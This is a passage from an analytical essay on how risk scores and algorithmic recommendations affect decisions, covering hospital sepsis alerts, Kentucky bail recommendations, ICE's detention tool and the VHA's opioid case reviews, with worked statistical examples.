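| Nurse acknowledged it | 12.2% | 73.4% |
| Physician acknowledged it | 12.7% | 72.3% |
| Lactate test within 12 hours | 10.3% | 14.2% |
| Intravenous fluids within 12 hours | 6.8% | 14.4% |
| Blood cultures during ward stay | 49.9% | 60.3% |
| New antibiotics during ward stay | 72.2% | 80.8% |
| Died in hospital within 90 days (all patients) | 3.1% | 3.2% |

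Staff on the masked wards acknowledged some alerts, probably because patients moved between wards. Most staff with visible alerts acknowledged them, and more of their patients received tests and treatment. Acknowledging an alert takes only a click, so the first few rows don't measure how many staff believed it. A smaller share of patients had alerts on the visible wards, so comparing only flagged patients can be risky. SCREEN's mortality analysis avoids this problem by including all patients.

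Raw mortality was almost identical in the two groups, but the adjusted relative risk of death was 0.85 with visible alerts (interval 0.77 to 0.93), or about one death avoided for every 206 patients. The adjustment changes the result so much because the trial ran through the COVID-19 pandemic, and patients with visible alerts tended to arrive later. On admission, 11.8% of them had COVID-19, compared with 5.2% of patients without visible alerts.

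If these patients' alerts had stayed hidden, we would expect roughly 3.8% of them to have died (3.2% divided by 0.85). This estimate comes from a statistical model of how mortality changed over time and differed between kinds of patient, during a period when hospitals were turning some of the wards into intensive care units. The researchers planned their analysis in advance, so they are unlikely to have picked a model because it gave a good result, but the model could still be wrong.

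The treatment figures provide a rough check on the result. Of 1,000 patients seen when alerts are visible, 146 trigger one. If the differences in the table are due to the alerts, about 11 more of these patients get fluids within 12 hours than would have otherwise, and about 13 more get antibiotics. The adjusted estimate implies 5 fewer deaths per 1,000. Few treatments save one life for every two or three extra people who receive them. Visible alerts may also have got other patients treated sooner or led nurses to watch them more closely. If they did neither, the estimate of lives saved is probably too high.

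Some outcomes were worse with the alerts. The adjusted odds of starting kidney replacement therapy, such as dialysis, were 20% higher (interval 11% to 31%), or about 7 extra patients per 1,000. The odds of an emergency call for cardiac arrest were 24% higher, and the odds of infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that antibiotics can trigger, were 30% higher. But fewer patients needed drugs to support their blood pressure, and infections with multidrug-resistant bacteria were less common. More antibiotic prescribing could explain the increase in *C. difficile*. More kidney failure alongside fewer deaths is harder to interpret, because the alert may have kept very sick patients alive long enough to need dialysis, or the adjustment may not have fully accounted for how sick they were.

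### Prompt and slow responders

Other evaluations had no masked alerts and needed another comparison. TREWS, a machine-learning alert for sepsis, prompts a clinician to confirm each warning. According to the systematic review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026), Adams and colleagues (2022) monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals and analysed 6,877 with sepsis. Adams and colleagues reported lower mortality when clinicians confirmed the alert promptly than when they did not.

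Everyone in this comparison had an alert, so it can't show the alert's effect. At best it shows the benefit of a prompt response, and even that is doubtful because clinicians chose which alerts to confirm quickly.

Suppose 60 of 100 flagged patients have textbook sepsis and a 10% risk of death, while 40 have a confusing illness and a 20% risk. Doctors respond promptly to 50 of the textbook cases and 10 of the confusing ones, but the speed of their response has no effect on any patient's risk of death. Of the 60 patients who get a prompt response, 7 die (11.7%). Of the 40 who get a slow one, 7 also die (17.5%). A prompt response therefore appears to cut mortality by nearly 6 percentage points, although it does nothing.

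The bias could also be in the opposite direction, if doctors rush to the patients who look closest to death. Adams and colleagues adjusted for recorded differences, but a doctor's reason for hesitating often isn't in the record. This unrecorded information, *U*, also complicates comparisons between judges and risk scores.

### A forecast in place of a control group

COMPOSER, a deep-learning sepsis model, sends an advisory to nurses in two emergency departments at the University of California, San Diego. Boussina and colleagues (2024) used data from the 705 days before its launch to forecast outcomes without it over the next 145 days. In-hospital mortality among patients with sepsis was 1.9 percentage points below the forecast, a relative fall of 17%. Amusa and colleagues equate this to 22 extra survivors.

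This study at least has evidence for the steps between the alert and the outcome. Each nurse received fewer than two alerts a month, and staff acknowledged nearly all of them promptly. Compliance with a standard set of sepsis treatments rose by 5 points. However, a forecast is a weaker benchmark than another hospital in the same months, because it can't account for an unrelated sepsis campaign that starts at the same time as the alert. The study ran from January 2021 to April 2023, so its baseline includes some of the worst months of the pandemic. Those months could have made the forecast too pessimistic, even with seasonal and other adjustments.

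Studies limited to patients with sepsis can also be biased if the alert changes who is diagnosed. Expected mortality in the COMPOSER study works out to about 11.2%, or 112 deaths among 1,000 patients. If an alert led doctors to identify another 200 mild cases, none of them fatal, mortality would be 112 out of 1,200, or 9.3%. That is also a fall of 1.9 points, even though the alert prevented no deaths. Whether this happened in San Diego depends on how far the study's definition of sepsis relied on tests and treatments that the alert prompted. Silent alerts avoid this problem because the software selects the patients before anyone responds.

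The estimated fall in deaths after Toronto's CHARTwatch system launched was smaller when researchers used a control group. The system warns staff about deteriorating patients and starts a special care pathway for those at high risk. Verma and colleagues (2024) studied 13,649 general-medicine admissions and found that deaths among patients not in palliative care were 26% lower after the launch. They then compared this change with the change among 8,470 admissions to other medical units without the alerts. Kosmidis and colleagues report that this controlled estimate was a 21% fall, with an interval from a 50% fall to a 24% rise.

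Accounting for the control group barely changed the central estimate, which is mildly encouraging. But the comparison is too imprecise to show whether CHARTwatch saved many lives or none. A similar study would need roughly eight times as many patients to reliably detect a 21% fall in deaths. News reports that the alert cut deaths by a quarter rely on the before-and-after figure.

### Randomised trials disagree

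CONCERN, another warning system for ward patients, had a much better result in a study with a stronger design. A 2024 preprint by Rossetti and colleagues reported a cluster trial that randomly assigned groups of patients to have the system or not. Mortality was 35.6% lower with the system, and hospital stays were 11.2% shorter. Amusa and colleagues consider the design robust but note that other improvement programmes may have been running at the same time.

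The reported reduction in mortality is large enough to raise doubts about whether the alerts caused all of it. If CONCERN flagged about half of the patients who would otherwise die, as Kaiser's model does for patients who deteriorate, staff would have to save about 7 in 10 of them. CONCERN may flag a larger share, or the trial may have overestimated its effect. Other hospitals should not expect the same benefit until someone repeats the trial elsewhere.

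By contrast, Wong and colleagues (2024) found no change in mortality, intensive-care admissions or length of stay over 12 months in a stepped-wedge study of a digital early-warning score.

In *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department*, Scott, Sevick and colleagues (2025) also found no clear benefit from a machine-learning alert. Four children's emergency departments in Colorado switched it on in random order between March 2022 and March 2023. Of more than 200,000 visits, 1,331 involved a child with suspected sepsis. Within an hour of suspecting sepsis, staff gave antibiotics and a rapid dose of fluid to 39.0% of these children when the alert was on and 38.9% when it was off.

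The result is less certain than that near-perfect match suggests. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.07, with an interval from 0.61 to 1.88. With a baseline of 38.9%, this means the true effect could be between a fall of 11 percentage points and a rise of 16. The estimate for children who developed septic shock was even less precise.

The main outcome could also miss the benefit of an alert that leads a doctor to suspect sepsis earlier. Suppose that without an alert, a doctor would suspect sepsis in a child at noon and start treatment at 1:10 pm. With an alert, she would suspect it at 11 am and start treatment at 12:10 pm. The child would be treated an hour earlier, but the doctor would miss the one-hour target both times because the clock starts when she suspects sepsis. A fall in septic shock would reveal the benefit, but this trial was too small to measure a modest fall.

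Still, this result could easily occur even if doctors paid attention to the tool. In an interview for CU Anschutz's *3 Qs for QI* (2025), two of the researchers said that these hospitals had run a sepsis improvement programme for ten years. If staff already recognised most cases, the alert had few opportunities to change treatment, just as a risk score changes few decisions when judges already agree with it. The clinicians liked the tool, saw it as an unobtrusive safety net, and were still using it six months after the trial. This is evidence that they found it easy to work with, but it doesn't show that the tool was effective.

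A 2026 trial by Barwise and colleagues tested a request much simpler to carry out. Software ranked patients who had complex needs and preferred a language other than English, then prompted bedside nurses by secure chat to call an interpreter. Kosmidis and colleagues report that, across 1,421 admissions to 35 hospital units, 44% of patients had an in-person interpreter with the prompts and 41% without them. The adjusted odds were 40% higher with the prompts, but the interval just includes no effect, and patients did not get their first interpreter any sooner. The effect of a prompt may be modest even when a nurse only has to make a call.

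### Separating the clinician from the alert

Nearly all these studies estimate the combined effect of the model, the staff who receive its alerts, their training and the response expected of them. Kaiser's program included remote nurses and extra rapid-response cover, while Duke's consisted largely of pop-up warnings. Kaiser's had a better result, but the scores and study designs also differed, so nobody can say how much the remote nurses contributed.

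In the terms used for courts, the package studies come close to estimating the effect of showing the score. They don't measure the effect of human discretion, which would require comparing reviewers' choices with an automatic response to every alert.

Hospitals could learn a good deal by recording which alerts reviewers dismiss, particularly if other wards run the same alerts silently. Let *q* be the share of alerts that reviewers dismiss and *d* the share of those patients who then deteriorate. Let *r* be the share who deteriorate among comparable patients with silent alerts. If dismissed patients get the same care as they would have had with no alert, the untreated risk of the patients whom reviewers accept is

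*a* = (*r* − *qd*) ÷ (1 − *q*).

Suppose reviewers dismiss 400 of 1,000 alerts and 20 of those 400 patients (5%) deteriorate. On the silent wards, 15% of flagged patients deteriorate, so about 150 of the 1,000 would have deteriorated without a response. That leaves 130 among the 600 patients whose alerts were accepted, a risk of about 22% compared with 5% for the dismissed group, so the reviewers are good at telling serious alerts from false alarms. If only 96 of the 600 actually deteriorate, the response has prevented 34 cases. The dismissal records alone couldn't have separated the reviewers' skill from the benefit of treatment, because staff treated the patients whose alerts they accepted.

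Even then, we wouldn't know whether a visit would have helped the 20 patients who deteriorated after reviewers dismissed their alerts. The hospital could find out by sending a rapid-response nurse to a random half of the patients whose alerts reviewers dismiss. This would be far easier to justify than jailing defendants automatically, because the automatic response is an extra bedside check. If visits reduced deteriorations from 5% to 4%, letting reviewers dismiss 400 alerts would avoid 400 visits but lead to 4 more deteriorations, and the hospital could decide whether to accept that.

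Randomising whether staff see an alert measures a different effect from a staggered rollout, because the rest of the hospital's organisation stays the same. In 2014, Kollef and colleagues randomly displayed alerts for some patients and withheld them for others. Escobar and colleagues, who call the trial rigorous, report that patients whose alerts were shown had shorter stays but no fewer deaths or intensive-care admissions. The trial was much smaller than the Kaiser study, so it may have missed a modest fall in mortality. The same staff treated both groups and may have started watching all their patients more closely, which would have hidden some of the benefit.

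Two other trials that randomised patients found benefits. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) tested an emergency-department sepsis flag that also notified a pharmacist. Among 598 patients, the flag reduced the time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and patients spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 without it, according to Taj and colleagues. The trial can't show whether the flag would have worked without the pharmacist. Shimabukuro and colleagues (2017) found that mortality was 12.4 percentage points lower with a machine-learning sepsis alert than with an older rule-based one, but they studied only 142 intensive-care patients, so the difference was about nine deaths.

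A hospital could isolate the reviewer's contribution by keeping the model and the treatment plan the same and varying who reads the alerts. It might randomly send each alert to a remote nurse, to the patient's own nurse or straight to the rapid-response team. Comparing the first two groups would show whether distance from the ward helps or whether the patient's own nurse has useful information that isn't in the record. Alternatively, a centre with many remote nurses could assign each alert to the next nurse on the rota and compare the nurses, as researchers have done with bail judges.

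## Adding or removing a recommendation

Many of the tools described so far gave people a score and also told them what to do about it. The printout in Dane County had both, as did the reports that bail judges read in the mid-Atlantic city, so studies of those courts can't show how much the advice mattered. Measuring that requires decisions that people made with the score alone, *D*(S), and comparable decisions that they made with the same score plus a recommendation, *D*(R):

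Effect of adding a recommendation = E[*D*(R) − *D*(S)]

A recommendation can affect a judge's decision even when it tells her nothing new about the defendant, as when she already knows that he is moderate risk and state policy recommends the same thing for every moderate-risk defendant. The recommendation makes one option the default, so she may have to explain choosing the other. It also changes whom people will blame if the case goes badly. A judge who releases a man on her own initiative will have to answer for it if he commits a robbery, but if the state recommended his release, she can say that she followed policy.

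### A judge who worries about blame

Albright incorporates the point about blame into a model of a judge who cares about her reputation. The judge chooses between harsh bail, which means money bail or detention, and lenient bail, which means release without paying. Harsh bail hurts her reputation only if the defendant stays in jail, because nobody can then confirm that she was right. If he gets out and misbehaves, her caution looks justified. When she sets lenient bail, her reputation suffers only if he misbehaves.

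Let *d* be the chance that harsh bail keeps the defendant in jail, and *p* the chance that he misbehaves after lenient bail. Let *J* be the cost to the judge of jailing him, and *B* the blame she expects if she is lenient and he misbehaves. She sets harsh bail when

*d* × *J* < *p* × *B*.

Suppose half of the defendants given harsh bail stay in jail, *J* is 1 and *B* is 4. Her expected loss is 0.5 from harsh bail and 4*p* from lenient bail, so she sets harsh bail for anyone whose risk is above 12.5%. If a lenient recommendation cuts *B* to 2.5, the threshold rises to 20%. Defendants whose risk is between 12.5% and 20% now avoid money bail, although her estimate of their risk hasn't changed.

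If recommendations work only by informing judges about risk, adding one where judges already know the risk level should not change their decisions. If recommendations work by reducing blame, adding one should make lenient bail more common among the defendants it covers, while lenient bail should stay as common as before among the rest.

### The advice Kentucky added in June 2011

Kentucky suits this test because its judges had risk levels before they had recommendations. From March 2011 to June 2013, pretrial officers scored every defendant with the same 12-question checklist. Scores of 0 to 5 were low risk, 6 to 13 moderate, and 14 to 24 high. The officer phoned a judge, described the case and could mention the risk level, but not the points behind it. From 8 June 2011, a new law added a recommendation against money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, but no recommendation for high-risk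 ones. To override the recommendation, a judge only had to give the officer a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

The state recommended lenient bail in 90% of cases, while judges had been granting it in about a third. According to Albright, to match what judges were already doing, the state would have had to recommend leniency only for scores below 4, rather than below 14.

Albright compares the change among low- and moderate-risk cases with the change among high-risk cases, which is a difference-in-differences. The same law told police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, and this could have altered the mix of people who came before judges, so the analysis leaves those offences out. (The paper puts the remaining sample at about 131,000 cases, though its main regression uses 142,466.)

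Lenient bail rose by about 15 or 16 percentage points more among low- and moderate-risk cases than among high-risk ones, an increase of about 50% from a starting rate of 31%. The rate for high-risk defendants hardly changed. Judges in Virginia seem to have treated a missing recommendation as a warning, but there is no sign of that in Kentucky, perhaps because judges there were already being told that these defendants were high-risk.

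That increase brings the rate of lenient bail to roughly 46%, which means the recommendation changed many decisions even though judges still overrode it in more than half of the cases it covered.

The main weakness is that Albright has less than three months of comparable data from before the law, because the state changed its scoring in March 2011. The two groups moved together in those months, but that is weak evidence that they would have continued to do so for the next two years without the law.

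### How the jump at the cut-off changed

A second method compares defendants just below and just above the line between moderate and high risk. After the law, those just below it got lenient bail 12.7 percentage points more often. That difference can't be attributed to the recommendation alone, because the risk label also changes at the line, and the share of defendants with an earlier felony conviction rises from around 40% to 60%.

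Both differences also existed before the law, when there was no recommendation on either side. Albright therefore subtracts the earlier jump from the later one, an approach called difference-in-discontinuities. The table gives the jumps in the rate of lenient bail at the tool's two cut-offs, in percentage points.

| Cut-off | Jump before the law | Jump after the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between moderate and high | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |
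| Between low and moderate | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

Among defendants with a score of 14, the lowest high-risk score, 16% got lenient bail, so an extra 6.2 percentage points is an increase of about 40%. The difference-in-differences estimate for defendants with a score of 13 is larger, about 10 percentage points on a starting rate of 18%. Both methods find a substantial effect, but there is too little early data to determine its size for borderline cases.

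### Judges who had not been using the risk level

The law also required officers and judges to discuss the risk level, which they could leave out of their conversations before June 2011. This complicates both methods, because some of the change may come from judges who were hearing the level for the first time.

After the law, defendants on both sides of the cut-off between low and moderate risk had the same recommendation, so the jump there reflects only the label. The jump was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after. If judges who heard the label always responded to it in the same way, they heard it in about 80% of cases before the law (7.9 ÷ 9.9).

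Let *R* be the effect of the recommendation at the upper cut-off, *L* the effect of the label "moderate" instead of "high", and *F* the effect of the difference in felony records. Then

before the law: 0.8*L* + *F* = 6.5
after the law: *L* + *F* + *R* = 12.7

and subtracting gives

*R* = 6.2 − 0.2*L*.

*L* is unknown, but it is at most 6.5 ÷ 0.8 = 8.1 as long as felony records don't make judges more lenient. *R* is therefore between 4.6 and 6.2 points. This is the 30–40% increase that Albright attributes to the recommendation itself, measured relative to the 16% rate just above the line.

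The range is less precise than it looks because it treats the 80% as exact. The gap between 7.9 and 9.9 could easily be chance, and the lower limit is sensitive to it. If judges had been hearing the level in only 60% of cases, then by the same algebra the recommendation effect could be as small as 1.9 points, and at 50% it could be about zero. If they had been hearing it in every case, the effect would be the full 6.2 points.

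Albright runs a simpler, more persuasive check on people arrested for misdemeanours who scored zero on the checklist, about 7% of cases. These defendants have no earlier convictions, missed court dates or pending cases, so a judge doesn't need a label to see that they are low risk. Lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points among them, from 66%. The newly compulsory label is unlikely to explain that increase.

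(The 50% and the 30–40% describe different groups with different starting rates, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much of the overall increase was due to the label.)

### Reconciling the two Kentucky studies

Stevenson's study of the same law found less impressive results. The early gains faded, and the number of people released barely rose. The two studies are more consistent than they appear.

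The estimates of the immediate change in bail decisions match closely. If lenient bail rose by 15 percentage points in the 90% of cases with a recommendation and not at all in the rest, the increase across all cases would be 13.5 points, compared with the 13 that Stevenson found.

The findings diverge when the outcome is release. Release rose by only 4 percentage points among low- and moderate-risk defendants, probably because many of those spared money bail would have paid it. A study of first decisions also leaves out later changes to bail. When a defendant in Kentucky hasn't paid within 24 hours, the pretrial officer tells the court, and the judge can change the bail. Some people who got money bail at first may therefore have been released a few days later on easier terms.

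The studies also cover different periods. Albright's data stop in June 2013 because Kentucky switched to the Public Safety Assessment the following month. Stevenson's continue into 2016, by which time more than half of the initial gain had disappeared. An average of 15 points over two years rules out a response that faded within two months, as it did in Travis County, but it doesn't show whether the effect lasted into a third or fourth year. The switch might have contributed to the later decline, since the new tool sorted defendants into risk levels differently.

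Finally, Stevenson measured what happened under the whole law, while Albright measured the gap between defendants with a recommendation and defendants without one. If Kentucky's judges became stricter with all defendants, the release rate would fall, but the gap would not necessarily shrink.

### Removing "release" from the immigration tool

United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) did the reverse of Kentucky and removed a recommendation from its risk tool, which officers use when deciding whether to detain someone facing deportation. Until 5 June 2017, the tool could recommend detention or release, or refer the case to a supervisor. That day, ICE reprogrammed it so that it never recommended release.

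*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compares decisions shortly before and after that date. Releases, including releases on bond, fell from around 10% to around 5% of decisions. By then the tool recommended detention in more than 9 out of 10 cases, and officers departed from its recommendations only slightly more often than before. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release.

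According to Hausman, officers had rejected the old release recommendations well over half the time but had almost never rejected a recommendation to detain. Advice that people usually reject can still matter a great deal. Suppose, hypothetically, that the tool used to recommend release for 12 of every 100 people and that officers detained 7 of them anyway. If the other 5 were released because of the recommendation, removing it would account for the entire fall in releases.

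ICE also altered the flight-risk scores on the same day, so officers may have detained more people because the people now looked riskier. And it made the tool refer cases to supervisors two-thirds less often, when some of the cases no longer referred might have ended in release after a second look. Hausman acknowledges that the data can't show how much of the fall came from the scores and how much from the recommendations, and Albright makes the same criticism. Comparing only people whose scores the update left unchanged would help, as the zero-score defendants did in Kentucky, but it would not remove the effect of fewer referrals.

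Officers could also reasonably have read the software change as a sign that management now expected them to detain almost everyone. Defense One's *DHS Alters Immigrant ‘Risk-Assessment System’ to Recommend Detention Every Time* (2018) quotes an official explanation that the change was meant to align the agency with an executive order on border security. President Trump had signed that order in January 2017, so the order alone can't explain a sudden drop in June. Unlike judges, the officers answer to supervisors, and Hausman suggests that this lack of independence may be why they deviated so rarely. *The Human Factor*, a study of the same officers, also concluded that political context altered how often they departed from the tool's scores.

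### When following advice makes decisions worse

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, work out what happens if people care about whether their mistakes went against a recommendation. Let *a* be the cost to society of jailing someone who would have behaved, and *b* the cost of releasing someone who misbehaves. A judge who cared only about these would detain anyone whose risk is above

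*a* ÷ (*a* + *b*).

With *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, the threshold is 25%. Now add a personal cost *e* for a judge who releases someone against a detention recommendation and turns out to be wrong, and another, *f*, for one who jails someone against a release recommendation and turns out to be wrong. The thresholds become

with a detention recommendation: *a* ÷ (*a* + *b* + *e*)
with a release recommendation: (*a* + *f*) ÷ (*a* + *b* + *f*).

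If *e* is 3 and *f* is 1, the judge detains people above 14% when the recommendation is detention, and only those above 40% when it is release.

Suppose a defendant's risk is 20%, given everything the judge knows, including the score. Releasing him has an expected loss of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, and jailing him has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so release is the better choice. But a judge who sees a detention recommendation will jail him, even though she has judged his risk correctly. McLaughlin and Spiess show that in some cases this effect is so strong that people would decide better without a recommendation.

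One remedy is to recommend detention less often than an algorithm deciding alone would choose it. Another is to give no recommendation in borderline cases, where the advice adds least and the judge's own information matters most. McLaughlin and Spiess find that hiding the score in these cases can also help if judges would otherwise read it as advice. Hiding it could never help a judge who used the score only as information.

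All this assumes that the judge and the designer of the tool agree about the harms of jailing and releasing people. If they don't, the designer may want the recommendation to influence the judge. Kentucky's legislature thought that judges set money bail too readily, and the recommendation moved them in the direction the legislature preferred. Albright's study doesn't show whether the new decisions were better, because it measures bail decisions and not what defendants did afterwards.

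### Is blame really the reason?

Albright's results are good evidence against the idea that recommendations matter only because they reveal the score. They are much weaker evidence that judges were protecting themselves from blame, because the test compares that explanation with only one alternative. An abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website has a more cautious version of the finding, that recommendations may change "the cost of certain decisions", which could include more than blame.

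The direct evidence about blame is anecdotal and comes from outside Kentucky. Albright cites judges in New York who said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, and part of the complaint was that the bail didn't fit the risk assessment. These cases show that officials have reason to think about blame, but not that Kentucky's judges did so in 2011.

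The theory of McLaughlin and Spiess helps to narrow down what kind of blame it would have to be. They give two reasons why people might dislike making mistakes against advice. One is outside scrutiny, such as audits or lawsuits. The other is loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more keenly than equal gains, where a person counts as a loss anything worse than what the recommended choice would have brought. (The thresholds of 14% and 40% are what their equations give for someone who feels losses twice as strongly as gains.)

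Scrutiny should make *e* large and *f* close to zero, since nobody can observe that a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. But Kentucky's only recommendation was for leniency, so *e* never applied. If judges responded to a recommendation only because they could be punished for visible mistakes made against it, Kentucky's should have had almost no effect. Blame can explain the actual increase only if a judge who follows the advice faces less blame than a judge who had no advice, as Albright's model assumes. Loss aversion could also explain the increase, even if nobody were scrutinizing the judges.

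The pattern across risk scores isn't clear evidence for blame either. In Albright's model the protection is worth *p* times the reduction in *B*, so it should matter ten times as much for a defendant with a 20% risk as for one with a 2% risk. The measured effect was about 15 points for defendants with a score of 0 and 10 points for those with a score of 13. The model could still be right, because a small push moves more decisions where judges are closely divided, as they were about the lowest scores (60% lenient before the law, compared with 18% at 13). But a disincentive that was the same in every case would explain the figures at least as easily. Examples are having to give a reason over the phone, though that is a small disincentive, and a judge's reluctance to go against what the legislature had just asked for.

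McLaughlin and Spiess consider such a fixed penalty for departing from advice as a variation on their model. In that version, people who dislike departing from advice in itself will sometimes follow advice that they know to be wrong, whereas people who fear only mistakes will ignore it.

Part of the recommendation's effect may still come from the information it gives judges. A judge who sees the label "moderate" knows only that the defendant's chance of misconduct is higher than for "low", not what that chance is. When the state recommends release for everyone in that band, she may conclude that moderate-risk defendants are safer than she had thought. Albright's model excludes this possibility by assuming that the recommendation conveys no information beyond the risk level. This explanation fits the zero-score misdemeanour cases poorly, but it could account for some of the change in the other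 cases.

The best support for the blame explanation comes from two findings by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang. In their mid-Atlantic study, judges became harsher after an unrelated defendant was arrested for a violent crime, which Albright suggests could reflect a fear of public scrutiny. That reaction doesn't involve a recommendation, but their 2024 paper, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges followed more detention recommendations just before standing for re-election. Loss aversion and the trouble of giving a reason have no obvious link to the timing of elections, whereas criticism is likely to hurt most before a vote. If recommendations protect judges from criticism, judges should also follow more release recommendations at such times, and it would be useful to know whether they do.

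A court could test this more directly by showing judges the recommendation in every case but putting it on the public record in only a random half. Judges who wanted protection from critics would follow the public recommendations more often than the private ones. If judges followed both equally often, another explanation would be more likely, such as loss aversion or respect for the policy.

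## Making departures from the recommendation harder

A Kentucky judge who wanted to set money bail against the state's recommendation only had to give a brief reason over the phone. Other institutions require more. Clerks in Poland's job centres had to justify a changed profile in writing, and call workers in Allegheny County need a supervisor's approval to screen out a flagged report. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, studied a hospital in Japan where doctors needed a password to override an alert. Some alerts stay on the screen until the doctor responds, and a "hard stop" blocks the order. Public scrutiny can make it harder to depart from a recommendation even without a formal rule.

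Some of these measures don't discourage departures. If a hospital requires a team of clinicians to review every high-risk patient, the score becomes harder to ignore, but the team can still decide to change nothing.

### When a departure is worth the trouble

Suppose a reviewer thinks that departing from the recommendation would be right with probability *p*. Let *G* be the benefit if she is right, *L* the loss if she is wrong, and *k* the cost to her of departing, such as paperwork or an awkward talk with a supervisor. She departs when

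*p* × *G* − (1 − *p*) × *L* > *k*.

If *G* and *L* are both 1 and *k* is 0, she departs whenever she is more than 50% sure. If *k* is 0.4, she has to be more than 70% sure.

Suppose two reviewers each disagree with the recommendation in 100 cases. Both feel 60% sure in 60 of those cases and 80% sure in the other 40. One reviewer is skilled and is right as often as she expects. The other is overconfident and is right 40% of the time when she feels 60% sure, and 45% of the time when she feels 80% sure.

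| | Departures | Right | Wrong | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled reviewer, no cost | 100 | 68 | 32 | +36 |
| Skilled reviewer, *k* = 0.4 | 40 | 32 | 8 | +24 |
| Overconfident reviewer, no cost | 100 | 42 | 58 | −16 |
| Overconfident reviewer, *k* = 0.4 | 40 | 18 | 22 | −4 |

Making departures harder stops both reviewers from departing in the 60 cases where they feel less sure. The skilled reviewer loses 12 points because 36 of those departures would have been good and 24 bad, while the overconfident reviewer gains 12 because the numbers are reversed.

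The accuracy of the remaining departures rises for both reviewers, from 68% to 80% for the skilled one and from 42% to 45% for the overconfident one. An agency that tracked only this accuracy would conclude that making departures harder had improved the skilled reviewer's work, when it had made her less useful.

Making it harder to depart from the recommendation helps where most reviewers are overconfident, as may be true of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied.

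Reviewers may not respond as simply as the rule assumes. Having to write a reason might make a reviewer look at the file again and judge better. Or she might avoid writing one by adjusting the answers she types in, as some Polish clerks did. Recorded departures would then fall without any drop in real ones.

### Written reasons and second signatures

Written reasons are easy to require, but there is very little evidence of how requiring them affects decisions made with risk scores. Kentucky began requiring judges to explain their overrides at the same time as it introduced the recommendation, so Albright's estimate combines the effects of both changes. Allegheny also introduced the flag and the rule about supervisors together, and nobody has randomly varied one without the other.

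A trial among primary-care clinicians, which involved no risk score, gives little reason to expect that requiring a justification will change decisions. Asking clinicians to justify opioid prescriptions had no significant effect on how many patients with short-term pain were still taking opioids after three months. Emails comparing clinicians with their colleagues reduced the odds that a patient was still taking them by about a fifth.

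When a defendant has a high risk score, a judge may also find it easier to justify detention than release, because she can cite the score to detain him but has to find her own reasons to release him. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a qualitative study of criminal courts, found that judges in pretrial hearings selectively cited risk scores to justify punitive decisions.

A court could measure the effect of requiring judges to explain overrides by randomly choosing the cases in which they must do so. Suppose that, of 100 defendants recommended for detention, judges release 50 when they don't have to give a reason and 30 when they do. Police rearrest 12 of the 50 and 9 of the 30. If the requirement never makes a judge more lenient, it has put 20 more people in jail and prevented 3 rearrests. Those 20 people had a rearrest risk of 15%, compared with 30% for the people judges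 still released, so the requirement would have led judges to detain the lower-risk defendants among those they would otherwise have released.

### Compulsory reviews for veterans on opioids

The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs hospitals and clinics for US military veterans, has come closest to randomising human review itself. Its STORM dashboard estimates the risk that a patient prescribed opioids will have an overdose or a suicide-related event in the next year. In March 2018, the VHA ordered its medical centres to set up teams from different specialties to review the care of every patient whom STORM rated "very high" risk, which at first meant the 1% of patients with the highest scores.

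The VHA later extended the rating to the top 5%, in February 2019 at a randomly chosen half of its 140 medical centres and in August 2019 at the others. Strombotne, Legler and colleagues, in *Effect of a Predictive Analytics-Targeted Program in Patients on Opioids*, used the staggered dates to study 44,042 patients with scores between the top 1% and the top 5%. Clinicians could consult the dashboard before and after the change, so the trial comes close to isolating the effect of having to review a patient, although the patient's risk label changed too.

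Over about four months of follow-up, clinicians recorded reviews for 29.8% of the patients covered by the requirement and 4.2% of the others. Covered patients also received, on average, half a precaution more than the others, such as a drug screen or a kit containing naloxone, which reverses overdoses. Most covered patients still had no recorded review, and Strombotne and colleagues report that the larger number of patients strained clinicians' time.

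The main outcome was serious adverse events, including overdoses, falls and suicide-related events. The requirement had no detectable effect on them (adjusted odds ratio 0.995, 95% confidence interval 0.875 to 1.132). If about 12% of patients would otherwise have had such an event, the confidence interval includes decreases and increases of up to about 1.4 percentage points. (The paper gives the rate as 12.2% in the text and 11.5% in a table, with no difference between the groups either way.) More contact with doctors may have led to more events being recorded, which could hide a real decrease.

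Mortality avoids that problem because the VHA records deaths wherever they happen, but the result is hard to interpret. Before adjustment, 6.9% of patients covered by the requirement died, compared with 6.7% of the others. After adjustment for date, medical centre and patient characteristics, the odds of death were 22% lower with the requirement (interval 6% to 35% lower). Strombotne and colleagues added this outcome after the trial had begun and label it exploratory.

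The adjusted figure implies that about 8.7% of the patients covered by the requirement would have died without it, well above the 6.7% who died in the control group, even though the two groups had almost identical risk scores. Some of the gap may arise because the researchers stopped following control patients when their centre switched, and so missed some later deaths. But the adjusted figure also implies that every 14 or 15 extra reviews prevented about one death within four months, which is a surprisingly large benefit for reviews that had no visible effect on overdoses or accidents.

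Later analyses of the same trial conflict. In *Impact of Mandated Case Review Policy on Opioid Discontinuation and Mortality*, Li, Barr and colleagues (2023) studied 10,685 patients on long-term opioid treatment. Under the review requirement, patients were 11 percentage points less likely to stop taking opioids, and their mortality was 3.3 points lower. This suggests that reviews protected patients from the dangers of losing their medication.

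Among patients newly diagnosed with opioid use disorder, however, the odds of dying within 90 days were 74% higher with the requirement (interval 6% to 187% higher). Rastegar, a physician commenting on the result, suggests that doctors may have cut opioids too quickly or had too little support to offer. The reviews might have affected the two groups differently. But if reviews also changed who was diagnosed, the newly diagnosed patients before and after the change would not be comparable.

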